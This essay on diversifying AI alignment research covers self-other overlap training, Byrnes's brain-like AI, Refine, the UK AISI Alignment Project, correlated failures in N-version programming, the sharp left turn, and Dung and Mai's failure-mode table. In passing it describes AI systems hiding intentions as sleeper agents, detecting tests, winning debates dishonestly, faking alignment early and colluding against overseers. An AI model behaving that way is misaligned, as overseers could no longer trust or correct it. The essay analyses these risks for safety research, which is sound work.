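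There has been little follow-up from AE Studio itself. As of February 2026, Carauleanu had not posted about the technique since March 2025 on the forum where he announced it, though he may have continued the work elsewhere. AE Studio lists the technique among its alignment projects. The original paper proposed a much harder test on sleeper agents, which are models that hide their intentions for long periods. *Artificial Empathy* (2026) calls the original method "primarily intuition-driven", says that it depends on finding the right representations, and tries instead to derive artificial empathy from first principles.

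AE Studio drew on neuroscience for an idea that machine-learning researchers might not have had. But a programmer who knew nothing about the insula could then run the training, and the measured results would still be valid even if the theory of empathy behind it were wrong.

### How closely AI has to resemble the brain

Self-other overlap requires an AI to resemble the brain only in a limited way. The model must represent itself and others differently, and deception must depend on that difference. Byrnes's proposal requires an AI that keeps learning and gets its motives largely from a reward function, as he thinks people do.

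Byrnes argues that today's language models still get most of their abilities from predicting text that people have written, even though companies now also use reinforcement learning. In one reader's summary of *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*, a model can learn something from every word it imitates, but needs orders of magnitude more text to learn anything new from rewards. If that is right, much of a language model's character probably comes from human writing, and the design of its rewards matters less than it would in a brain-like AI. More reinforcement learning would make Byrnes's work more relevant to language models.

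Byrnes thinks superintelligent AI will come from a more brain-like design than language models. In *Foom & Doom 1* he estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance expect language models to lead smoothly to superintelligence. One reader pointed to the opposing view of the researcher Beren Millidge, that machine learning has "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". But Millidge's claim is about the part of the brain that learns. Current AI could resemble the cortex closely and still have nothing like the innate drives that make people care about one another.

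At the end of 2025 Byrnes guessed that language models would stop improving before they could run the world by themselves, though he conceded they were still improving. Since then AI has settled hundreds of open questions in mathematics and theoretical computer science, which makes an early halt harder to believe. These results don't refute him, because he is concerned with the ability to keep learning, as a person does over years in a new job. In March 2026 he argued that a model cannot acquire this ability by imitation.

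On present evidence, AI resembles the brain more in what it learns than in where its motives come from. Byrnes's work is best understood as insurance against a kind of AI that few other safety researchers are preparing for. Its value depends on how likely this kind is to arrive, and on whether it arrives before language models have determined how things turn out.

An AI that closely resembled the brain might still lack empathy towards people. *New publication in iScience* (Turhan, 2026) reports an experiment in which researchers shifted people's appetite for risk and asked them to predict other people's choices. The participants used their own decision-making as a guide, but apparently not when the other person had a very strong attitude to risk. An AI that understood others this way might do worst with those least like itself, and all of its users would be very unlike it.

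### What the brain-based bets need

Byrnes's bet can succeed only if the developers of a brain-like AI notice that it is dangerous while they can still control it, and then look for a better reward function. He expects most of them to dismiss the risk of extinction. They would have little time, because he assumes that other groups would be a few months to two years behind. The instincts would also have to keep working in a mind that thinks much faster than people and has no equals.

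The roadmap's simulation routes need much faster data collection. All seven routes need a better theory of which features of the brain make it safe, because copying a brain accurately could also reproduce its capacity for cruelty. AE Studio's method has to make models honest when their aims differ from the user's, and the effect has to last. A more capable AI might notice what the training had done and undo it, or further learning might gradually remove the overlap, since treating other people's experiences as one's own leads to wrong predictions. People remain empathetic despite making such errors all their lives, and a neuroscientist who found out why would contribute something that AE Studio's experiments cannot.

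Brain research could also help engineers build the kind of AI that Byrnes fears. Some of his colleagues at the Astera Institute, which has funded him since 2022, are trying to build brain-like AI. Someone who works out how the cortex learns may give these teams the part they lack. Studying innate drives is probably safer because, according to Byrnes, engineers could build a powerful and ruthless AI without understanding those drives.

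## Two programmes that set out to widen the range of approaches

Two programmes have tried to make alignment research more varied. Refine, a three-month incubator in 2022, looked for unusual thinkers and asked them to invent their own research agendas. The Alignment Project, which the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched in 2025, publishes research questions sorted by discipline and pays experts to work on them.

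### Refine and its five participants

Adam Shimi ran Refine at Conjecture, an AI company in London, with money from the Long-Term Future Fund. He thought none of the existing approaches to alignment would fully solve it, though many might be mistakes worth building on. He also argued from the history of science that difficult discoveries usually depend on evidence from many people who see a problem differently. But newcomers found it hard to get into conceptual research, which tries to clarify the alignment problem and propose solutions, and the few mentors mostly taught their own approaches.

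Shimi wanted more people like Byrnes, Wentworth and Kosoy, who each had their own research agenda. He looked for "relentlessly resourceful thinkers with unorthodox shapes of minds", paid them a stipend and brought them together, first in France and then in London. The participants spent two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and on how researchers can learn about alignment at all. For the next ten weeks they came up with ideas, wrote them up and got feedback. Shimi, a generalist, did most of the mentoring himself because he thought specialists would draw participants towards their own picture of the problem.

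Five people took part, four from continental Europe and one from Southeast Asia. Two knew the alignment field well, two had thought about it a lot on their own, and one was fairly new to it.

A few weeks after the programme ended, Shimi assessed it in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022). Two participants were pursuing their own research bets, but these were not radically different from established approaches. Of the other three, one was still developing a bet, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one wanted more training before working on alignment directly. Shimi had aimed for radically different agendas, so he scored the result 0 out of 5 and called the pilot a failure.

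Shimi was still pleased with much of it. The participants had published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, become more productive and met many researchers. All five said they would highly recommend Refine and that it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done. Several alignment researchers told Shimi that the participants had gained a deep understanding of the problem. Other researchers were negative, but he gave the praise extra weight because people in the field are so critical. Any good training programme might provide these benefits, though, and Shimi had started Refine to offer something other programmes didn't.

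### Recruiting from one community

Shimi's first explanation was that he had advertised Refine on websites and in chat groups used by effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, and rationalists, who write about reasoning and often about AI. The people who responded were alike in many ways, and he saw no chance of getting a linguist or a sociologist. None of the participants was British or American, but coming from different countries adds little variety if everyone reads the same websites.

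People who learn about alignment in one community tend to pick up the same account of the danger, the same list of approaches and the same objections to each. An organiser can choose the most unorthodox people, but only from those who apply. The choice of judges can narrow the range of approaches further. Shimi had arranged for established researchers, including Byrnes, Wentworth and Kosoy, to assess some of the participants' work. They could quickly recognise an idea that had already failed, but they might also dismiss a linguist's agenda because it started from assumptions they didn't share.

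Wider advertising may not be enough. PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behaviour in Biological and Social Systems) is a fellowship that brings researchers from other fields into alignment. Shimi credited it with a more diverse cohort than his own, but reported that it too had trouble with the fields most different from alignment, such as the social sciences. This is one outsider's remark from 2022, so it is little evidence of how PIBBSS has done since. The difficulty is plausible, though, because a sociologist may first have to persuade people that sociology is relevant, whereas a mathematician can start with a conjecture somebody else has written down.

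Shimi also blamed his selection of participants and his teaching. He thought a programme like Refine needed people who wanted to start conceptual alignment work immediately, could handle the strain of independent research, had their own ideas and learned from mistakes. Every participant fell short on at least one of these. In hindsight, he would also have started with an overview of existing research and exercises in finding flaws in models of alignment.

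These changes might have produced better researchers without widening the range of approaches. Most people who want to start alignment research immediately already follow the field, and an overview of the field would give everyone the same picture of the problem early on. Without an overview, though, outsiders could spend three months reinventing ideas that others have already rejected.

### What five people can show

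Founding a new research agenda is rare, so five participants are too few to measure how often a programme like Refine would succeed. If each had a 10% chance, which would be impressive for a three-month course, a cohort of five would produce no new agendas 59% of the time. If each had a one-in-three chance, the cohort would still produce none 13% of the time. Shimi would have needed 29 participants with no successes to rule out a 10% rate with 95% confidence. That figure assumes the participants' chances were independent, but his five came through the same advertising and had the same mentor.

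Shimi also judged them within weeks, whereas Byrnes spent years reading neuroscience before he published his mechanism for social instincts. Refine had only one cohort and no comparison group, so nobody can tell whether the recruitment, the selection or the teaching mattered most. No linguist took part, so the programme also can't show whether a linguist would have done better.

Shimi's account shows that an organiser can look for radically different thinkers and still recruit from a single community. One case is enough to establish that this happens. Shimi knew where he had advertised, so his account of the recruitment is more reliable than his guesses about what would have worked.

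### Whether new agendas were the right target

Shimi planned no further cohorts. Doing Refine properly would have taken more effort, and he thought another training programme, SERI MATS, was doing well at producing conceptual researchers. He also considered himself worse at field-building than almost everyone he knew who did it, while hardly anyone else was doing his kind of research on how to approach alignment. This last reason is close to what economists mean by comparative advantage.

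SERI MATS was not a full replacement. A participant in its pilot remembered the pilot as more open-ended than later rounds, which were more like apprenticeships. Shimi thought the main thing SERI MATS would not do was reach very different kinds of people.

By then he had also come to doubt the goal of creating new researchers and agendas. In his retrospective for Conjecture, he argued that pursuing it avoids the main difficulty, working out what would actually solve alignment and who is best suited to do it, and leaves these questions to the next generation. He thought this could be the right approach if there were plenty of time, or if he had no plan of his own, but he believed he had one.

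Shimi's doubt weakens the own-field argument's premise about variety, since a new agenda can still be irrelevant. But his alternative only works if somebody already has a good idea of what needs doing. The team behind the Alignment Project thought it knew enough to write a list of the work needed.

### Questions for each discipline

UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* has eleven headings: information theory and cryptography, computational complexity, economics and game theory, probabilistic methods, learning theory, reinforcement learning, cognitive science, interpretability, benchmark design, methods for adjusting trained models, and AI control. UK AISI chose areas it thought the AI safety community underrated. It told experts to go straight to the parts that interested them, so a complexity theorist could start on a problem without first surveying the whole field.

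Most of the headings belong to mathematics, computer science or machine learning. Economics and cognitive science are the closest to the social sciences, and sociology, linguistics and biology have no headings. The list extends well beyond the fields of the people Refine attracted, but it omits many of the fields from which Shimi had found it hardest to attract people.

The fund began with £15 million and had grown to £27 million by February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Its other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences, public bodies in Canada and Australia, and ARIA. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, an average of about £450,000 each if the whole £27 million went to them.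 In *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the UK government said the successful projects were in eight countries and promised a second round in summer 2026. But UK AISI now says on its website, *The Alignment Project*, that it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

Several of the grants went to experts betting on their own field. Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues are applying the economics of rules, incentives and information. One of their questions is what an AI system should remember and forget, a choice that employers cannot make for human staff. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method that settles on solutions according to a known probability distribution. If it works at scale, developers might be able to steer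 training away from simple, misaligned solutions. The Canadian institute Amii (2026) announced that its researcher Bei Jiang will use statistical tools for rare events to study AI failures that ordinary tests miss.

Other grants went to people already working on AI safety. One supports LawZero, a non-profit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who is on the fund's advisory board. Another pays for a team at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen (2026) to study whether AI models can tell when someone is testing them.

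The ELLIS grant lasts two years, and the fund recommended projects of six months to two years, so much of the research should still be under way at the end of 2026. The applications already show that hundreds of institutions will propose alignment research if someone offers them suitable questions and enough money, though UK AISI's figures do not show how many of the applicants were new to the subject.

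### How the funder steers experts

UK AISI's staff know less than cryptographers and economists about those fields' tools, but more than most of them about whether an approach to alignment can work at all. By writing the questions, the staff can supply the judgement about relevance that newcomers to alignment lack. Companies on InnoCentive similarly posted problems for outsiders to solve, but the companies could test whether a solution worked.

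The fund continues to steer applicants after they have read the list. Under UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, applicants choose the priority area closest to their proposal and may explain in their problem statement why the problem matters to the fund's priorities. Shortlisted applicants then spend about a month improving the proposal with a research sponsor. A separate panel assesses the revised proposal. Sponsors don't sit on the panel, so that they can't argue for projects they helped to write.

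This gives experts some protection against the streetlight problem. If a game theorist has removed everything difficult from a question to prove a theorem, a sponsor may point this out before the theorist spends a year on the proof.

However, the selection criteria suit some long shots better than others. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), a proposal must pass on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's capacity to deliver. UK AISI had no preference between immediate and long-term benefits, but applicants without evidence of successful work were less likely to be funded. A long shot can meet these criteria if its early steps are manageable and will produce something useful. An expert who needs to spend two years confused before producing any results would struggle to meet them, and Wentworth thinks people working on the hard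 problems often need such a period.

### When the funder is wrong

UK AISI acknowledged that many of its questions concern scalable oversight and debate because its team has concentrated on them. It said this emphasis was not a judgement of their importance and that it planned to develop the other areas further. Experts from several disciplines who start from this list could still end up relying on the same idea.

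Debate depends on the truth being easier to defend than a falsehood. Irving, whose team ran the fund, told 80,000 Hours about experiments at OpenAI in which this could fail. People debated physics problems before a judge who didn't know the answers, and a dishonest debater could win with a long, complicated argument that contained a mistake neither debater could find. The honest debater could only insist that there was a mistake somewhere. Irving says this problem can produce wrong answers in any scalable oversight method, and that nobody has a good solution.

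A cryptographer could make debates harder to tamper with, an economist could improve the debaters' incentives, and a cognitive scientist could help judges avoid common errors. But if all three projects assume that an honest debater can find the mistake, they could all fail for the same reason. If the three researchers instead worked on how to find the mistake, only one of them would have to succeed.

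The harm from a shared mistake depends on the number of projects. Suppose a funder has a 60% chance of choosing a problem that matters, while experts choosing separately each have only a 20% chance. A project has a 5% chance of success if its problem matters and no chance otherwise. If the projects are otherwise independent, the chance of at least one success is:

| Number of projects | All on the funder's problem | Each on a problem its expert chose |
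|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24% | 10% |
| 60 | 57% | 45% |
| 200 | 60% | 87% |

Steering works better for a small programme because the funder is more likely than the experts to be right. But the steered projects' combined chance of success cannot exceed 60%, however many the programme funds, and with more than about 90 projects the experts do better without steering.

The experts' advantage disappears if they all make the same mistake. If they all learned what matters from the same forum, and that shared view has a 20% chance of being right, the chance that any of them succeeds is at most 20%. Recruiting from one community, as Refine did, can therefore work less well than having a well-informed funder list the questions.

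A funder can get some of both benefits by reserving money for proposals that reject its view of the problem. UK AISI accepted ideas that were not on its list, but applicants still had to convince its reviewers that the ideas were relevant. Having many backers may also help, since each could score proposals by its own criteria. When OpenAI joined, the company's Mia Glaese said that the field needed independent teams testing different assumptions. But AI companies have reasons to prefer research that fits the systems they already build.

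### From a fund to a single organisation

In June 2026, Irving and other researchers from the UK AISI team started a non-profit called Resolution with people from Timaeus, the organisation built around singular learning theory. Resolution argues that most safety research at AI companies has narrowed to too few approaches, almost all of them experimental. It plans to pursue many theoretical and experimental approaches at once, led by a handful of research directors with substantial freedom to choose their own research and staff. It chose to stay outside the AI companies partly to avoid being drawn into the same work as everyone else.

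Resolution expects researchers on different bets to fill gaps in one another's work. For example, learning theorists might discover when in training a model's behaviour is easiest to change, while work on scalable oversight could help them decide what to change it to. Frequent contact would make such combinations more likely and could let researchers warn one another about obstacles, but it could also spread mistaken assumptions. Resolution also expects most of its impact to come from using AI to automate research, so several of its bets could fail together if AI systems produce subtly wrong alignment research that people cannot catch.

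The money is also more concentrated than in the Alignment Project. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base grant of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. The base grant is about three times the Alignment Project's £27 million. Coefficient Giving is initially Resolution's only funder, and it also backs Tsimerman's institute. A small part of the new grant is meant for Resolution to pass on to outside researchers.

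## Independently written programs that failed on the same inputs

Engineers who build aircraft controls and railway signals also worry about several attempts failing for the same reason. A spare copy of a program doesn't protect against a mistake in the program, because the copy contains the same mistake. In N-version programming, separate teams write several versions from one specification, the versions run side by side, and the system follows the majority. If each version failed on one input in a thousand and the failures were independent, two given versions would fail together on one input in a million. In the 1980s, researchers tested whether versions written by separate teams fail independently.

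### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes an experiment in which 27 students separately wrote the same program. Nine were at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. The program was a simple missile-defence system that checked radar readings against 15 conditions, most of them geometric, and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, but could use any reference books. To enter the experiment, each program had to pass 200 random tests, which were different for each program so that they would not remove the same faults from all of them.

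Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs. For each input, they compared each program's 241 results with those of a reference program and counted a failure if any differed. The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23, including those six, were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. The worst failed on 9,656.

To test independence, they used the programs' individual failure rates to calculate P, the chance that two or more would fail on the same input if failures were independent. If n is the number of inputs and K is the number on which at least two programs failed, then

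z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P)).

The statistic z measures how far the number of joint failures exceeds the expected number, in units of the variation that chance would produce. If the programs failed independently, their individual failure rates would lead to about 127 joint failures in a million inputs, give or take 11. There were 1,255, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once. This gave a z of 100.51, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

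The students' shared background doesn't seem to explain this. In a preliminary analysis, every common fault turned up at both universities, and the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others. Some of the mistakes were easy to make. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the program used. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, remembered only one of the two angles such points can form, 0° and 180°.

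### The objections and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped invent N-version programming, and three of his former students argued that Knight and Leveson had not tested it properly. They objected that the programming process was casual, that the experiment used a class project and a short program, and that there was too little testing. They also said that experiments at UCLA had given different results.

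In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson pointed out that the UCLA experiments had also used students, and that the UCLA programs were less reliable than their own wherever UCLA had published failure rates. The most recent UCLA experiment had found few identical faults, but its published results did not include a test for independent failures. Two programs can fail on the same input because of different faults, so a low count of identical faults doesn't show that failures are independent. Knight and Leveson had seen this in their own programs, sometimes with faults in unrelated parts of the code.

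They also cited a NASA experiment with 20 programs, which used a development method close to UCLA's. The group that analysed the failures included one of the critics, and it also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. This is stronger evidence than the argument about students. A stricter process might still reduce joint failures, but the critics had not measured whether it did.

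Knight and Leveson never concluded that N-version programming was useless. On average, their single programs failed on about 700 inputs in a million, while groups of three that voted by majority failed on about 40. If failures had been independent, as the theory assumed, the groups would have failed on about one.

### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown how programs could fail together even if their authors had no contact at all. They gave each input x a difficulty, θ(x), which is the share of all the programs people might write for the task that would fail on it. Two programs written separately both fail on x with probability θ(x) × θ(x), so on any particular input their failures are independent. But nobody knows which input will come next. Averaged over all inputs,

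chance that both fail = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The squared average is what independence predicts. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard.

For example, suppose half the inputs are hard and half are easy, with 18% of programs failing on each hard input and 2% on each easy one. The average failure rate is 10%, so if failures were independent, two programs would both fail 1% of the time. Instead, they both fail on 3.24% of the hard inputs and 0.04% of the easy ones, an average of 1.64%. The extra 0.64% is the variance of the failure rate across inputs.

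One program's failure suggests that the input was hard. In the example, 90% of failures happen on hard inputs, so once the first program has failed, the second has a 16.4% chance of failing instead of 10%. Consistent with this, Knight and Leveson's students gave surprisingly similar answers when asked in a questionnaire which parts of the problem had given them the most trouble.

Good programs can have this problem too. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, the average program fails on only two inputs in 10,000, but up to 10% of programs fail on a few of the inputs. Having five programs vote cuts the failure rate by a factor of about 100. If the programs failed independently, voting would cut it by a factor of more than 100,000.

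### Methods with different weaknesses

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, all the programmers have the same difficulty with each input. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended it to teams that use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. If method A has difficulty θ_A and method B has difficulty θ_B, then

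chance that both fail = (average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other too. If they tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative, and the two programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. In the table, the first program always comes from the method in the example above, whose programs fail 18% of the time on the hard half of the inputs and 2% on the easy half.

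| Second program's method | Failure rate on the first method's hard half | Failure rate on its easy half | Both programs fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same method | 18% | 2% | 1.64% |
| Equally reliable on every input | 10% | 10% | 1.00% |
| Opposite weaknesses | 2% | 18% | 0.36% |
| Opposite weaknesses, but much less reliable | 15% | 60% | 1.95% |

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) warn in *Modelling software design diversity* that a method can be very different from the first and still make a worse partner than a second program written by the first method. A second method is useful to the extent that it works where the first one fails. In the last row, the second method does badly mostly where the first does well, but it is barely any better than the first on the inputs that cause 90% of the first method's failures.

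Opposite weaknesses are hard to find in practice. Littlewood and Miller calculated a positive correlation from Knight and Leveson's data. The correlation was negative in data from another experiment, but Littlewood and colleagues call that experiment rather contrived and doubt that anyone could justify assuming a negative correlation in a real project. Methods can still be worth combining without having opposite weaknesses. If two methods are equally reliable on average, a pair of programs with one from each should do better than a pair from a single method whenever the covariance is smaller than that method's variance.

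### Differences that leave the hard parts hard

AI has made it easy to write many versions of a program, and two studies from 2026 tested which differences between the programs' authors matter. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave Knight and Leveson's specification to AI coding agents built on 23 models, each working in three programming languages. Forty-eight programs passed the 200 entry tests. Of a million inputs, 429 made at least two of these programs fail, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently.

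Programs written in different languages or by different agents still failed on the same inputs. Of the pairs in different languages where both programs failed at least once, more than half failed on exactly the same inputs. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that encloses them, which is a mistake an author can make in any language. The circle through all three points can be larger. Voting still helped, as it had in 1986. It reduced the average number of failures from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three.

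*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, many of them small or fairly old, on 224 programming problems. About 66% of pairs of programs failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Voting among five programs gave 44% of the reliability improvement that independent failures would have given, but only 24% when one model wrote all five. Telling the models to find unconventional solutions made almost no difference.

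So some kinds of variety reduce joint failure much more than others. Using different models helped somewhat, probably because different models have difficulty with different problems. Asking the same model to be original left it with the same difficulties. Separate groups that automate alignment research with the same few AI models could therefore share blind spots, as might Resolution's own bets.

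### From inputs to possible worlds

For research bets, the inputs correspond to possible states of the world, and each program corresponds to one team's attempt to make AI safe. Nobody knows which state is the real one. The difficulty θ of a state is the share of attempts that would fail in it, which is low in some states and high in others.

Separate teams can easily have the same weakness. The cryptographer, economist and cognitive scientist all have debate projects that assume an honest debater can find the mistake. If that assumption is false, their projects would all fail, even if the three had never met. One person could also work on projects with different weaknesses. Byrnes's research on human social drives is most useful if powerful AI learns in much the same way as the brain, whereas a training method for language models is most useful if it doesn't.

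AE Studio calculated that 100 independent bets, each with a 1% chance, would have about a 63% chance of producing at least one success. If each bet instead has a 2% chance in the same half of the possible worlds and no chance in the rest, its overall chance is still 1%. But the chance of at least one success falls to about 43%, and adding more such bets could not raise it above 50%. If 50 of the bets can succeed only in one half of the possible worlds, and the other 50 only in the other half, the chance is about 64%, slightly higher than with independent bets.

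With just two bets, the difference almost disappears. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1.99% if they are independent and 1.98% if both depend on the same half of the possible worlds, so a researcher with only one colleague on a long shot can mostly ignore shared weaknesses.

Funders can create shared weaknesses by giving too much guidance. Knight and Leveson argued that UCLA's 64-page specification fixed so many of the algorithms that the programs were practically identical in design. A list of research questions leaves much more freedom, but a list that describes how to make AI safe, as well as what safety requires, could have a similar effect.

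The biggest weakness of the analogy is that nobody can rerun research bets a million times. Knight and Leveson could count joint failures directly because they had a reference program that supplied the right answers. Alignment researchers will see only one state of the world, and may not learn whether an approach has failed until it is too late to try another. The division into halves and the 2% in the example above are therefore guesses, and no experiment could correct them. Even for software, Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing cannot justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability life-critical systems need. Littlewood and colleagues add that engineers can rarely estimate how difficult particular inputs will be for a new project, because they would first have to write a great many versions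 of the program.

The programmers also all worked on the same problem in isolation, while alignment researchers work on different problems and read each other's results. As at Resolution, this contact could prevent shared mistakes or spread them. We therefore can't use the software experiments to estimate how strongly research bets are correlated.

A closer parallel may be the search for faults in a single program. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, showed that repeating one method gives diminishing returns, because the faults it missed the first time are probably hard to find with that method. They may be easy to find with a different one. The researchers thought that combining different methods was more likely to bring real benefits than writing different versions of a program, and that its effects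 were easier to measure.

Knight and Leveson doubted that it would be enough to rely on chance for variety. They noted that hardware engineers look for ways several components could fail together, then change the designs to make this less likely. Alignment researchers can begin to do the same by listing the conditions under which each technique fails and looking for conditions that appear on more than one list.

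## Whether different alignment techniques fail for the same reasons

In July 2022, Nate Soares of MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, informally compared about fifteen approaches to alignment, from training AI systems to be truthful to persuading AI companies to cooperate. He considered how each would address the problem he thought most likely to kill everyone, and concluded that most would not address it at all.

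### The problem Soares thinks most plans avoid

Soares expects that an AI system will at some point become good at a very wide range of tasks, including many unlike anything in its training, and that its alignment will not carry over to new situations as well as its abilities do. He calls this the "sharp left turn" and had described it a month earlier in *A central AI alignment problem*.

His analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had many descendants, and it gave them drives, such as hunger, that usually helped them do so. Then people became clever enough to invent birth control. Much of their new ability came from culture and textbooks instead of genes, so selection had little chance to correct their aims. An AI system might likewise gain abilities by some route other than training, and its developers might not be able to train out the bad aims that came with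 those abilities.

Soares illustrates the difficulty with an AI that is supposed to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond is easy to define as carbon atoms in a particular arrangement, but he thinks nobody knows how to build an AI that would keep pursuing it after a sharp left turn. Truth is much harder to define, so in his view a plan that starts with a truthful AI assumes that somebody has already solved the hard part.

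Soares has similar objections to plans that look quite different. One plan is to train an AI system to report what another system knows. He thinks the second system's concepts could change until the reporting system no longer understands them, and that if the reporting system is capable enough to keep up, researchers can't be sure it is honest. Another plan divides work among many narrow AI services. He expects these either to be too weak to matter or to include one capable enough to raise the same alignment problem.

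He counts at least nine approaches that assume the hard part away or try to avoid it. He thinks about three that MIRI supported address some of it, including the work of Vanessa Kosoy, whom ARIA later funded. One or two others, including Wentworth's theory that different minds tend to form the same concepts, might help if they succeeded far beyond his expectations.

Soares doubts Wentworth's main hypothesis, but writes that he would start to like humanity's odds if two hundred people were pursuing "a hundred pretty-uncorrelated agendas" of that sort. He agrees with the own-field argument that variety is valuable, but only among approaches aimed at the hard part of alignment. He would not be reassured by a hundred approaches that would all fail if the sharp left turn happened.

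### Replies from the researchers he criticised

Soares wrote most of his post as imaginary conversations and warned that he was probably misrepresenting people, and some of them said he had. A co-author of the paper on truthful AI replied that it was partly about governance, and that nobody had meant truthfulness training by itself as a plan for the central problems. Stuart Armstrong said Soares had focused on a minor part of his work, in which an AI asks people to label ambiguous data. Armstrong's team mainly wanted an AI to find several ways to extend its goals to new situations, including some that humans would survive, and then choose among them. Armstrong's approach is at least an attempt at what Soares was asking for, so Soares's tally may be too harsh.

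Rohin Shah accepted that his approaches would not help much with a sharp left turn, but he thought one was unlikely and was trying to solve alignment in the scenarios he did expect. He found the analogy with evolution unpersuasive because nobody was trying to make people care how many descendants they had, whereas developers can look for bad aims and train against them. Ngo gave Soares's view perhaps a 20% chance of being right.

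Paul Christiano, whose Alignment Research Center was working on ways to get AI systems to report what they know, complained that the argument was too vague to guide research. He listed four ways an AI might gain abilities outside ordinary training, such as searching for solutions internally or working out how to think better, and saw no reason any of them would make his approach fail. He wanted Soares to describe what an AI might actually be computing when the approach failed. Wentworth objected that stating a problem concretely can be the hard part, though he largely accepted Christiano's explanation of how his team worked.

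Byrnes's later review, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, also presents the opposite case, that alignment carries over to new situations better than capabilities do. He ends up mostly pessimistic.

How much a new approach adds depends heavily on how likely a sharp left turn is. Suppose the field has nine approaches that each have a 10% chance of success without a sharp left turn and no chance with one. For someone who puts the chance of a sharp left turn at 20%, a tenth approach of the same kind would add 3.1 percentage points to the chance of at least one success, while an approach with a 2% chance that works only after a sharp left turn would add 0.4 points. For someone who puts the chance at 95%, the first would add 0.2 points and the second 1.9. Ngo and Soares could therefore agree about the weaknesses of every plan and still recommend different work to the next researcher.

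### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

The philosopher Leonard Dung and the machine learning researcher Florian Mai made a more systematic comparison in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025). They begin with defence in depth, the practice of using several protections so that some may hold when others fail. Nuclear engineers rely on it, and AI companies say they will too. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* compares the protections to slices of Swiss cheese with holes in different places, and concludes that layers of flawed techniques can protect much better than one.

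That conclusion depends on whether different techniques fail for the same reasons. Dung and Mai imagine ten safeguards that each have a 10% chance of failing, where disaster requires all ten to fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of disaster is one in 10 billion. If they are perfectly correlated, it is 10%, and a single safeguard with a 1% chance of failing would be better than all ten. Even a 1% chance of a situation that defeats all ten makes the chance of disaster at least 1%, which is 100 million times the independent figure.

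They examined seven techniques:

- **Human feedback:** people rate a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce answers that score well.
- **AI feedback:** an AI system does the rating, using principles that people have written down.
- **Weak-to-strong generalisation:** a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, in the hope that the model will do better than its supervisor.
- **Debate:** two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge.
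- **Representation engineering:** researchers find patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken them.
- **Scientist AI:** developers build a system that explains observations and answers questions but has no goals of its own. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed it.
- **Iterated amplification:** a person splits a hard task into easier ones for AI systems, developers train a new system to match the combined result, and the cycle repeats.

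A failure mode, in their definition, is a condition under which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety. They chose seven that might affect many techniques:

- **Safety tax:** developers can't or won't pay the extra cost of the technique.
- **Capability jump:** AI becomes extremely capable, or its abilities increase suddenly.
- **Early deception:** a model starts pretending to be aligned early in its development.
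- **Collusion:** AI systems that are supposed to check one another cooperate against people.
- **Emergent misalignment:** training on something narrow, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in many other areas.
- **Hard evaluation:** judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- **Bad generalisation:** a model behaves well in alignment training but dangerously elsewhere.

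The table gives their verdicts, with "yes" where they think a technique has the weakness.

| Technique | Safety tax | Capability jump | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard evaluation | Bad generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI feedback | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
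| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

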